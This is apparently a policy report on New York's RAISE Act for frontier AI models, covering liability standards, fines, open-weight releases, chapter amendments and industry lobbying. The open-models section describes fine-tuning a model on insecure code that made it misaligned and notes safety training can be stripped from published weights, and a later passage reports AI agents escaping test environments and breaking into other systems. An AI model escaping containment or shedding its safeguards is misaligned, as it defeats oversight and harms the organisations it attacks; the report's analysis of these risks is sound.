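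The bill also did not say whether a court should consider what rival companies had already released. A developer might have argued that its model created little new risk because a rival's model already offered the same help. If every company could rely on that argument, only the first developer to release such a model would break the rule.

Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, also called the term "critical harm" vague. That objection is weaker, because the bill defined the term with numbers and specific causes. The uncertainty lay mainly in the words "reasonable" and "appropriate". The AI Alliance's complaint that the protocol lacked standards was stronger, because a company could not know in advance which precautions would satisfy a court.

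Bores defended the choice by saying that exact instructions would soon be out of date. He also said that about as many people had asked him for more detail as for less. This explains why the bill did not list specific tests, but not why it left out an agency that could publish and update guidance.

In May, Bores had described the bill as "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", with an outside audit and the standard of reasonableness as checks on them. The sponsors removed the audit in June, so the standard of reasonableness became more important. AEI had objected that a model which passed an audit should not also have to meet a test of reasonableness, but that objection no longer applied without the audit.

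### Penalties and lawsuits

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also issue an injunction ordering a company to take or stop an action, or declare that the company had broken the law.

The fines were small compared with the cost of the models. A $10 million penalty would have been less than a tenth of the computing cost of any full-size frontier model under the bill's definition. Neither maximum fine increased with the amount of damage. An injunction that kept a model off the market could have cost a company far more. The bill did not say how to count violations, so it was unclear whether a month of unlawful deployment would have been one violation or many.

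The bill did not give private individuals a new right to sue. Victims of a disaster could still have brought ordinary claims, such as negligence, because the bill left other laws in place. A company's published protocol might have helped them by showing what precautions the company had said it would take.

Labenz suggested that Bores could soften the bill by requiring a safety plan but doing less to police what was reasonable. Bores answered that without some standard, a company could publish a single sentence and call it a plan. He said the bill, including its threshold of 100 deaths, was already a compromise. The 2026 amendments nonetheless roughly followed Labenz's suggestion, with a mandatory plan and no ban.

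### Liability for what users do

The AI Alliance said the bill would make developers liable for uses of their models that they could not control. Project DISCO argued that the law should hold responsible whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, who will sometimes be the business that builds a product on a model, or the person using it. It also objected to audits and to a clause overriding contracts, but the sponsors had removed both before the vote.

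The three conditions for harm by another person partly addressed the main complaint. A developer could also argue in court that someone else was to blame. Liability under the bill meant a penalty or a court order in a case brought by the state, because the bill gave victims no new claim for damages.

Project DISCO's argument is stronger for businesses that build on a model. A hospital or bank that connects a model to its own systems may know more about the danger than the model's developer, yet the bill imposed no duties on such a business unless it was itself a large developer. The sponsors' choice to put the duties only on large developers still makes sense for biological weapons, because the developer can test the model before anyone else has access to it, while a customer sees only its own small part of the model's use.

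### Open models

The bill would have applied the same standard to publishing a model's weights as to offering a chatbot on a company's website. It had no separate rule for open releases, and its definition of "deploy" covered making a model available for copying and modification.

Opponents argued that the same standard would have unequal effects. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* again raised the problem of unforeseeable misuse, and the Consumer Technology Association warned that the bill would discourage smaller companies from contributing to open models. The bill would have imposed no duties on those companies unless they became large developers, but they depended on larger ones to keep publishing models.

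Labenz pointed out to Bores that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but cannot stop someone who has the weights from removing that training. Changing a model can be very cheap. In a study Labenz had contributed to, researchers spent about $25 training an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and its output began to include malicious views on unrelated subjects.

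Bores replied that the bill was neutral between open and closed models and let each company choose how to control the risk. A company could, he said, monitor use on its own platform, limit powerful features to trusted customers, or publish the weights. He asked whether critics thought any capability was too dangerous to publish, such as detailed help with a powerful biological weapon. If they did, he said, they had accepted that openness has a limit. He doubted that the bill would change current practice, because as far as he could tell no existing product had reached that level of danger. He added that lawmakers could amend the bill if it began to shut down open development.

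This is a good answer for the models of 2025 but less reassuring for more capable ones. Once a model can give substantial help with a pathogen, a developer that keeps control of the weights can monitor requests, block users and fix mistakes, but it loses these options if it publishes the weights. If nobody finds a way to make safeguards survive modification, the neutral rule would in practice forbid some open releases while allowing the same model behind a company's own controls.

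### Trade secrets and security details

The bill let a developer redact the published version of its safety protocol where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers. The developer could also redact information that state or federal law required it to keep confidential or otherwise control.

The definition of a trade secret was broad, covering business, scientific and engineering information that was valuable because others did not know it, if the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Much of a detailed testing procedure could fit that definition, so the larger danger may have been that companies would publish too little. The attorney general could have requested the full protocol and checked whether each redaction was necessary, but the bill did not require anyone to do so.

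Giving the state the full text could have exposed the parts of the protocol that a company had kept from the public. The bill added no special exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets the public request government records. That law already allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. A company would have had to rely on those general exemptions and on the state's cybersecurity to keep those parts confidential.

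## How did the governor's economic plans for AI bear on the bill?

By the time the Legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul had spent a year and a half promoting New York as a center of AI research and business. The bill could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the technology industry told her that such a law would drive away the companies she wanted to attract.

### Empire AI

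Hochul's main AI project was Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes that share a supercomputer. Large models need thousands of specialized chips, which few universities can afford alone. Empire AI buys machines for its members with money from the state, universities and private donors.

Hochul proposed the consortium in her annual State of the State message in January 2024. StateScoop's *NY governor Hochul proposes AI research center* reported that she wanted $275 million from the state and $25 million each from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. She chose the University at Buffalo as the site and said she wanted New York to be "the capital of AI development", according to the University at Buffalo's *UB ready to be the home for Gov. Hochul’s proposed $400 million* (2024).

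Lawmakers approved the plan in that spring's budget. CNYBJ's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* lists seven founding members: those four universities, the state and city university systems (SUNY and CUNY), and the Flatiron Institute, a research center in Manhattan. Public and private funding totaled $400 million. On April 30, 2024, Hochul met industry leaders in New York City and called the project the state's "Erie Canal moment". She hoped it would make New York the next Silicon Valley, according to WRVO's *Artificial intelligence initiative could be New York state's next Erie Canal* (2024).

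SUNY announced that the first phase of the computer started at Buffalo in the fall of 2024 and that the university asked for proposals for a larger, permanent center. In 2025 the consortium received another $165 million. StateScoop reported that $90 million came from the state budget and $25 million from SUNY. The other $50 million was matching money from three institutions that joined that year: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester.

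The consortium then had ten members and more than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to University at Buffalo (2025). The two announced state contributions, $275 million and $90 million, total $25 million more than that, probably because the first included $25 million from SUNY that did not count as state capital.

The RAISE Act hardly conflicted with the Empire AI consortium. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Bores said he saw the bill as aligned with the consortium's work. The consortium was also unlikely to train a frontier model, because training one could cost about $139 million, more than a quarter of all the money Empire AI had raised, and its members need the computer for many separate projects.

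The amended Act exempts the consortium anyway. The New York State Legislature's text exempts universities only to the extent that they are doing academic research, but it exempts Empire AI without that condition. The exemption makes little practical difference. Even if the consortium did train a frontier model, its revenue would be far below $500 million, so without the exemption it would have only the lighter duties of a small developer.

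### Chips, data centers and jobs

Hochul's industrial policy for AI also covered the chips that models run on. In October 2022, the memory-chip maker Micron announced plans to invest up to $100 billion near Syracuse over two decades or more, and the state offered it up to $5.5 billion in tax credits. In her State of the State book, Hochul (2026) proposed a center for chip design in the New York City area. In the same chapter, she proposed "Empire AI Beta", the next stage of the supercomputer, and an AI research center at SUNY Binghamton. The Paypers reported that the Binghamton center had $55 million in donations and capital.

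Hochul's proposals for regulation were in a different chapter, on protecting consumers and workers, and included the new oversight office, labels on AI-generated content and limits on deceptive AI material in elections. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Affordability still top of mind for Hochul* (2026) observed that she was trying to attract AI companies while adding restrictions on what they did.

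Hochul promoted Empire AI as a source of jobs, but in January 2025 she also announced that the state would ask companies giving notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. The Department of Labor began asking in March.

Hochul became much stricter about data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. They use a lot of electricity, and residents worry that supplying them will raise household bills. In January 2026 she proposed making data centers "pay their fair share". In July she signed an executive order that stopped construction of large data centers for a year, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). FOX 5 NY's *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul wins reelection, AP projects* called it the country's first statewide pause of its kind.

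The pause did not necessarily contradict Hochul's efforts to attract AI companies. A company can employ engineers in Manhattan and run its models in another state, so New York can gain the office jobs without supplying the electricity. But the pause restricted the industry more directly than anything in the amended RAISE Act, and Hochul imposed it by order, without the Legislature.

### Would strict rules drive AI companies away?

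Industry groups argued that the bill would damage New York's economy. By November 2025 the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

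In The American Prospect, Dayen quoted an advertisement claiming that the bill would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs". The advertisement came from a group belonging to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by AI investors and executives. The advertisements and statements in these reports include no estimate of the jobs at risk and don't identify any company that planned to leave.

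Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, made a more careful argument. In WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), the group's president, Julie Samuels, called California's SB 53 workable and said that copying it would create "a de facto national standard". A company that follows the same rules in both states can write one safety framework and train its staff once. That is a sensible reason to match forms and definitions, but it is not evidence that companies would leave over a stricter rule. Samuels herself pointed out that every major technology company was in both New York and California.

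The bill's $100 million spending threshold was the simplest answer to the trade group's claim that the bill was an eviction notice for 9,000 AI startups. A startup that had raised $60 million in total could not have reached that threshold. The bill could have covered the AI startups that do raise billions of dollars, but the trade group's phrase suggests small businesses.

Moving would also have achieved little, because both versions cover models developed or offered in New York, wherever the company is based. A developer that moved its headquarters and all its engineers from Manhattan to Texas but kept selling its chatbot to New Yorkers would have the same duties and face the same penalties. To escape the law, it would also have to stop serving a state of nearly 20 million people.

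A company developing a model in New York could take itself outside the law by moving that work elsewhere, but only if it also did not release the model in the state. Few developers of general-purpose models would have a reason to withhold them from New York, because the market is too valuable.

The AI Alliance had predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York, which they could do without relocating. Under the bill as passed, a company might have withheld a model if it could not tell whether a court would find the risk unreasonable. This was a real potential drawback, but it came mostly from the ban on dangerous deployments. The duty to publish a safety plan gave companies little reason to withhold a model.

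A strict law could also have discouraged companies that it did not cover. A founder choosing between New York and another state might have taken the RAISE Act as a sign that lawmakers would add more regulation and might later lower the thresholds. This effect would be hard to measure, and the law's opponents offered no evidence of it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that New York's bill, as passed, would not have discouraged companies, because SB 53 lacks that bill's ban.

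### Donations and the question of motive

People on both sides of the bill raised money for Hochul while she was considering it. On October 3, 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant. AI experts and software engineers attended, and the event raised nearly $250,000. Hochul later traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future and had opposed the bill for months. San Francisco Public Press (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported both efforts but gave no date or total for the San Francisco trip.

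Without that total, nobody can say which side raised more. Bores's event was a small part of Hochul's campaign finances. She had about $21 million on hand by July 2026, according to *Buffalo Bills owners stuff Hochul campaign coffers after stadium support* (Vielkind, 2026), so $250,000 would have been a little over 1% of it.

San Francisco Public Press also stated, without giving an amount or date, that Leading the Future had donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. Dayen reported on the same network and described Conway as a recent donor to Hochul, but did not mention a gift from the super PAC. The Public Press claim needs better evidence, such as a campaign finance filing. The money that industry groups spent on advertisements and text messages against the bill did not go to Hochul.

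In December, after these events, Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text close to California's law, as Tech:NYC had publicly asked. Critics saw a connection between the events and her proposal. Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that she had left the bill unsigned for months to get as much as possible from both sides. Bores attributed her rewrite to pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

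Gounardes took part in the talks, so his account is good evidence that investors pressed hard, but it is weaker evidence of why Hochul decided as she did. Dayen's sources were inferring the reason for the delay, and many New York bills reach the governor only at the end of the year.

Hochul's earlier record offers a simpler explanation than the donations for much of what happened. She was promising to make New York the capital of AI development more than a year before Bores introduced his bill. With that aim, she might well have chosen California's text without any donations, particularly after another Democratic governor had signed it. The donors may still have influenced her by getting her attention or strengthening a view she already held, but the known dates and sums are not enough to tell whether or how they did.

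In a statement to Dayen, Hochul's office said she was committed to "advancing AI responsibly" but did not discuss the fundraisers. In July 2026, when Vielkind asked about donations from the owners of the Buffalo Bills football team, her spokesperson said contributions did not influence her decisions.

### Public opinion and re-election

Supporters of the bill could point to public backing. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026) called the bill "wildly popular" because of its 84% support in the June 2025 poll, though that figure was probably due largely to how the pollster described the bill. San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in support among the 79 sent to legislators. Letter writers are not a representative sample, but the count shows that the bill had an active group of supporters.

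The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, organized dozens of parents to ask Hochul to sign the bill with few changes. One of them, Mary Rodee, had lost her teenage son to suicide after an online extortion scam. That harm was quite different from the disasters the bill addressed, so her support suggests that some people saw the RAISE Act as a test of whether the state would stand up to technology companies in general.

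Hochul could also gain politically by opposing President Trump, who wanted to limit state AI laws. About two-thirds of New York voters viewed him unfavorably, according to WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026). Signing a version close to California's law let her defy him without adopting the rule the industry disliked most.

On November 3, 2026, Hochul won a second full term against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County. Hudson Valley Post's *New York Election Results* (2026) reported that she led by more than 20 points the next morning, with 87.6% of the vote counted. She had won by about 6 points in 2022.

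The election result is weak evidence of how voters viewed the RAISE Act. Both campaigns centered on the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026), and Hochul constantly tied Blakeman to Trump. AI came up in her advertising through the data center pause, which she promoted alongside energy rebates and childcare. Her campaign evidently thought restraining data centers would win votes.

### How Hochul's language changed

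On December 8, 2025, with the RAISE Act still unsigned, Hochul presented New York first as a supporter of the AI industry, telling reporters, "We are an AI supportive state." But she was already defending state regulation too, saying it would be "devastating" if the federal government stopped governors from protecting their citizens.

When the governor signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her for largely following California. In January, Tech:NYC (2026) praised her plans for the oversight office, Empire AI and the Binghamton center, saying she was combining innovation with "common-sense policy and protections".

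By autumn the governor was speaking much more about the dangers of AI. At a Manhattan news conference on September 21, 2026, she said the law was necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril". She called Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down a model. In November she described a national model for regulation that put communities above corporations, according to The Paypers.

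By then, Hochul had good policy and political reasons to sound tougher. AI agents had since escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, and executives of major AI companies had themselves called for slower development. She was also six weeks from an election against an ally of Trump.

Some of the governor's language stayed the same. Her office was already calling New York's approach a model for the nation in December 2025, and she had opposed federal limits on state laws throughout. Spangler's account of the September event mentions no proposal to restore the ban on dangerous deployments, which the governor had negotiated out of the bill. Bores and Gounardes, who had written the ban, stood beside her as she announced the first full-time hire for the office that would carry out the law.

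## How can a New York governor rewrite a bill that has already passed?

A New York governor can strike individual spending items from a budget bill, as Hochul did 15 times in 2024, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2024* (2025), but she has to accept or reject any other bill whole. To change one, she negotiates with legislative leaders before signing it, and they promise to pass a second bill that rewrites parts of the first in exchange for her signature. People in Albany call the second bill a chapter amendment because a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

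### Delivery and the deadline to sign

The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after the Legislature delivers it. If she does nothing while the Legislature is in session, the bill becomes law without her signature. Once the Legislature has adjourned for the year, she has 30 days from that adjournment to sign, and any bill she leaves unsigned dies, which is called a pocket veto. The Legislature usually stops meeting in June without formally adjourning for the year, so the ten-day rule still applies in December.

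The constitution sets no deadline for delivering a passed bill to the governor. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) explains that the Legislature legally decides when to send a bill, but by long practice waits until the governor's office asks for it. Delivery of the RAISE Act took 180 days, from June 12 to December 9, 2025. Hochul signed it on December 19, at the end of her ten days to act on it.

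The wait gives the governor's staff time to study the hundreds of bills that lawmakers pass in June. It also moves the hardest bargaining into the holidays. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator from Manhattan, told Bragg and Mellins that the wait helped the governor "run out the clock" while the press and public were paying less attention. Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2025) reported that Hochul requested delivery of nearly 100 bills in one week that December and vetoed 48 of them that Friday.

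### The bargain over a second bill

The talks are private. They usually involve the governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), an explainer by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government. Lobbyists, advocacy groups and state agencies press for changes from outside. Most of the Legislature's 213 members take no part.

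Once the negotiators agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues an approval memorandum outlining the changes. The sponsors then introduce those changes as a new bill with its own number. Both chambers have to pass it and the governor has to sign it, which usually happens between January and March.

The original text is the law until the governor signs a second bill amending it. Reinvent Albany gives the example of a bill that cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, which the governor signs on the promise of a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until she signs the second bill, and $12,000 afterward.

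An approval memorandum can be vague about the changes agreed to a bill. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The long passage that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quoted from it mentions published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new office, but not the removal of the ban on dangerous deployments.

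One sentence of the memorandum did not become law. Hochul wrote that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew, but the reporting section in the Legislature's text of the second bill has no such provision. Developers can presumably describe those limits anyway, since nothing in the amended Act forbids it.

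### Why sponsors accept

A sponsor who refuses a chapter amendment risks a veto. MultiState noted that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its text with California's.

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. The RAISE Act had passed with 58 votes in the Senate and a reported 119 in the Assembly, enough to override a veto if legislators had voted the same way again.

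In practice, those votes gave the sponsors little leverage. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) called overrides "unheard of in Albany" and did not expect one even for the 60 or so vetoed bills that had passed unanimously. Democrats held two-thirds of both chambers from 2021 through 2024 but never overrode a veto. By June 2025 they no longer had a two-thirds majority in the Senate, according to Cozen O’Connor's *New York Note* (2025), so an override would have needed Republican votes.

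Legislators also have to negotiate the state budget with the governor a few months after the vetoes, and she has the stronger position in those talks. Richard Gottfried, who served in the Assembly for 52 years, described an override to Bragg and Mellins as "the nuclear option" and said governors have "bigger bombs". Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested passing and delivering important bills in January or February. The ten days would then run out while members were still in Albany and could respond to a veto.

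Sponsors also benefit from the deal, because they can announce a new law even if the governor has changed most of it. On the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors called it a "legislative win" over millions of dollars in lobbying in a release on the New York State Senate website. Hoylman-Sigal, who had sponsored two heavily amended bills, preferred an amendment to a veto because a sponsor can try later to pass the rest. Advocates were less hopeful, saying they find it hard to raise enthusiasm for the part the governor removed once she has signed the rest.

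Sponsors sometimes hold out because they think a governor is bluffing. Assembly member Linda Rosenthal said in City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) that governors avoid vetoing bills that protect vulnerable people or animals because it looks bad. But in 2024, Hochul vetoed a bill to let people with felony convictions serve on juries after completing their sentences. Its supporters had refused an exception for serious felonies and sex crimes. She has also vetoed the Grieving Families Act four years in a row. That bill would let relatives sue for emotional damages over a wrongful death, and its sponsors rejected her much narrower versions.

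### What holds each side to the agreement

No law requires either side to keep its promise, and Reinvent Albany describes the agreement as a handshake. The governor carries most of the risk once she signs the first bill, because she can no longer veto it. If lawmakers had never passed the second RAISE Act bill, the original would have remained law, with its ban on dangerous deployments and fines of up to $30 million.

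Even so, as of 2023, Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that lawmakers had blocked or a governor had vetoed. The practice also survived a change of party control. In 2019, a new Democratic majority in the Senate passed six amendments to bills from the previous year, when Republicans had controlled the chamber. This was an easy test, since the original bills had passed with almost no opposition.

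This record probably exists because the same people bargain over dozens of bills every year. If legislative leaders broke one promise, the governor could respond with vetoes the following December. Lawyers treat the second bill's passage as nearly certain. The New York City Bar Association, reviewing Hochul's decisions on bills in 2025, said that the amendments "will be adopted next session".

A governor can also avoid relying on a handshake agreement. City & State's *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) reports that Hochul planned to let the 2025 Medical Aid in Dying Act die, probably by pocket veto, and sign a new version after the Legislature passed it in 2026. The text she objected to would then never become law, even for a few weeks.

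### How often governors use it

Hochul has used chapter amendments heavily since taking office in August 2021. Counts for three years come from New York Focus, including its *Here's Every Bill Hochul Vetoed in 2022* (2023). The 2025 figure of 88 amended bills is the 228 she vetoed or amended minus the 140 she vetoed.

| Year | Bills passed | Bills amended by agreement | Bills vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
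| 2021 | Nearly 900 | More than 150 | Fewer than 60 |
| 2022 | 1,010 | 115 | 165 |
| 2025 | 856 | 88 | 140 |

Bragg and Mellins found that by January 2024 Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. In 2025 the share was closer to one in ten. Such amendments are fairly common, but those to the RAISE Act were unusually extensive.

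The practice also predates Hochul. City & State counted more than 100 approval messages in the first three years of George Pataki, a Republican who became governor in 1995, but only 13 in his last five. Cuomo issued fewer than 40 in six of his ten full years. His use of them rose in 2019, when Democrats took control of the Senate. Bragg and Mellins explained that business groups had relied on Senate Republicans to stop bills they disliked, and now took their objections to the governor. Technology companies similarly took their objections to the RAISE Act to Hochul.

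### Secrecy and weakened laws

Critics mainly object that a few people privately rewrite a bill the whole Legislature has passed. The Legislature also votes publicly on the second bill, but by then the leaders have settled its terms, so a hearing or floor debate is unlikely to change them. Reporters are also less likely to cover complicated amendments than a veto.

The LLC Transparency Act of 2023 is often cited as an example. Lawmakers had voted to create a public database of the people who own limited liability companies, which money launderers use to buy property anonymously. A real estate lobbying group warned of identity theft, and Hochul's office negotiated the public database out of the bill, leaving the information available only to law enforcement and regulators. She cited privacy, although the bill already let owners with privacy concerns apply for a waiver. Reinvent Albany said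 it would have preferred a veto, because the public would then have seen what had happened.

The Birds and Bees Protection Act, from the same month, drew a more divided response. It restricted certain pesticides, and Hochul obtained a waiver for farmers with serious pest problems. The New York Farm Bureau praised the change, as did several environmental groups in the governor's press release. Judith Enck, an environmental adviser to two earlier governors, said the administration's role was "always gut the bill, never to strengthen it" and worried that other states would copy a flawed model.

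Enck overstates the pattern. Senator James Sanders said Hochul had tightened one of his bills by cutting the time mortgage providers have to send borrowers information from 60 days to 30. The RAISE Act amendments removed the ban but also added a regulator with power to write rules.

Defenders of chapter amendments usually say they repair mistakes. A bill may cite the wrong section of law or give an agency a duty it cannot carry out, and Reinvent Albany accepts that a chapter amendment can fix this faster than starting again. Such mistakes are common because lawmakers pass hundreds of bills in the last days of a session. The RAISE Act had a small one, a clause that named the attorney general twice, but correcting it would not have required the Legislature to repeal the entire article.

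Hochul's office and Cuomo's former spokesperson, Rich Azzopardi, offered a second defense, that bargaining produces laws from bills that would otherwise be vetoed. The figures for 2021 fit this claim well, but those for later years fit it less well. In January 2024, Bragg and Mellins found that Hochul had vetoed a slightly smaller share of bills than her three most recent predecessors. A year later, New York Focus found that she had vetoed a larger share in her first three full years, which excluded 2021.

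Hochul has said she would rather negotiate before bills pass, but Gottfried pointed out that the Legislature considers thousands of bills, and the governor's staff could spend all their time negotiating ones that were never going to pass. The staff had more reason to pay attention to the RAISE Act than to most bills, since both chambers were considering it from March and it faced strong industry opposition.

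### The passage of S8828

Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version of the second RAISE Act bill, A9449, on January 6, 2026, the day before the session opened. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows the Senate version, S8828, going to the Rules Committee on January 8. The gap between these dates probably explains why accounts give two different starting dates.

The Senate passed S8828 on January 28 and sent it to the Assembly, which referred it to the Ways and Means Committee. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 on February 25 and passed it on March 11. The Legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27, 98 days after signing the original bill.

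### Eight days in March

The original RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting December 20 as the first day, that was March 19. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, so going by the printed dates, the original text was formally in force for eight days, from March 19 through March 26.

The Legislature could have avoided this. It finished work on S8828 eight days before the deadline but delivered the bill one day after it.

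One section of S8828 changed the original law's starting date to January 1, 2027, and took effect immediately. The repeal of the old article and the new article replacing it were to take effect on the same date as the original law. This wording works well if the governor signs before the original law begins. She signed afterward, so S8828 postponed a law that had already started. It did not make the postponement retroactive or otherwise address the period when the original law was in effect.

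Lawyers gave clients conflicting dates for when the Act would take effect. Four days after the December signing, Berman and Oberfield expected enforcement to begin in the spring. In early 2026, Alston & Bird told clients that the Act would take effect on March 19, and described its original duties and fines. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) relied on reports of a January 2027 date, while Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gave July 1, 2027, which matches neither the original Act nor the amended one.

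Before the second bill passed, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that he did not think anybody in state government was "treating that date as real". He called the signed version a placeholder. He was predicting enforcement and did not say whether the text would be legally in force. Digital Policy Alert recorded the Act as entering into force on March 19 "with a grace period", but neither law contains one, and the entry describes the amended duties, which Hochul had not yet signed.

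After March 27, lawyers focused on the new date. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Polk both explained the final version without mentioning the eight days. There is no sign that the governor's office or the attorney general commented on them either.

In theory, a large developer broke the law if it released a frontier model that week without a New York safety protocol. New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a repeal, so the attorney general might still have an argument for suing. But a court would probably be reluctant to fine a company for ignoring a text that the governor and both chambers had publicly agreed to replace.

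## How was the December 2025 agreement reached?

After both chambers passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, the people who had been lobbying legislators turned to Governor Hochul, who would decide whether to sign it. As of early August, she had not said publicly whether she would, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). In December she proposed to lawmakers that they replace the bill's entire text with California's.

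### Requests for a veto

Two trade associations asked for a veto on June 17, five days after the votes. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. It also said the bill would eliminate legal protections that developers used to manage that risk. This probably referred to the clause voiding certain contracts, which the sponsors had deleted on June 9.

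NetChoice sent a fuller letter, *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, in which Hedger (2025) argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for the acts of criminals, rely on vague standards and slow research in New York. He also argued that requiring companies to write about AI's potential harms was compelled speech and raised a First Amendment problem.

Hedger compared AI developers to carmakers, which are not liable when a driver speeds. But carmakers can be liable for an unsafe design, and the bill included a similar test of whether a different design could reasonably have prevented the harm. His objection to vague phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriately reduce" was stronger.

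He based his free-speech argument on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the federal appeals court for the western states objected to a California law that required companies to give opinions on the harms of their websites. That court's rulings do not bind courts in New York. The argument would also apply to California's SB 53, which requires companies to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, so copying that law's text could not have resolved his objection.

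Transformer reported that the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told Hochul the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". By late June the industry also wanted her to veto a bill on health data and one requiring warnings on social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). She vetoed the health-data bill that December.

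### What the AI companies said

The companies that build frontier models said much less in public than their trade groups. On June 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had no official position on the bill. Zeff reported that Clark worried it could hurt smaller companies. Dazed quoted Clark calling the bill "overly broad/unclear" and complaining that a company would have no way to correct a deficient safety plan before facing a penalty.

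Gounardes told Zeff that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to cover small companies. The bill did exclude them, since it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million. He did not address Clark's other point, and the bill had no grace period for fixing a bad plan.

Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The registration shows that the company wanted to talk to officials, but not what it asked them for.

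OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to Zeff in June. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance, which openly opposed the bill.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the most openly hostile to the RAISE Act. Anjney Midha, one of its general partners, called the bill "yet another stupid, stupid state-level AI bill" on X and said it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. By August the firm and Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto.

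Bores had tried to settle objections earlier. He told Transformer he had given the leading AI companies a draft about a year before, and another in December 2024. Some replied with substantive comments. He said California venture capital groups chose not to suggest edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

The sponsors thought the companies' conduct in Europe weakened the objections. On August 21, Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. The code requires the makers of the most advanced models to write safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

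That is good evidence that large companies could tolerate most of New York's requirements, but weaker evidence that they accepted the ban. The code is one way to comply with an EU law that already binds them, and it lets each company define acceptable risk in its own framework, whereas New York would have let a court decide. Meta had refused to sign the code.

### The money

The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. City & State (2025) reported that the network had sent legislators a memo against the bill in June. Transformer examined state disclosure records and found that the network's contracts with lobbying firms were worth more than $250,000 for the year. One firm, J Strategies, was to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and running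 online petitions.

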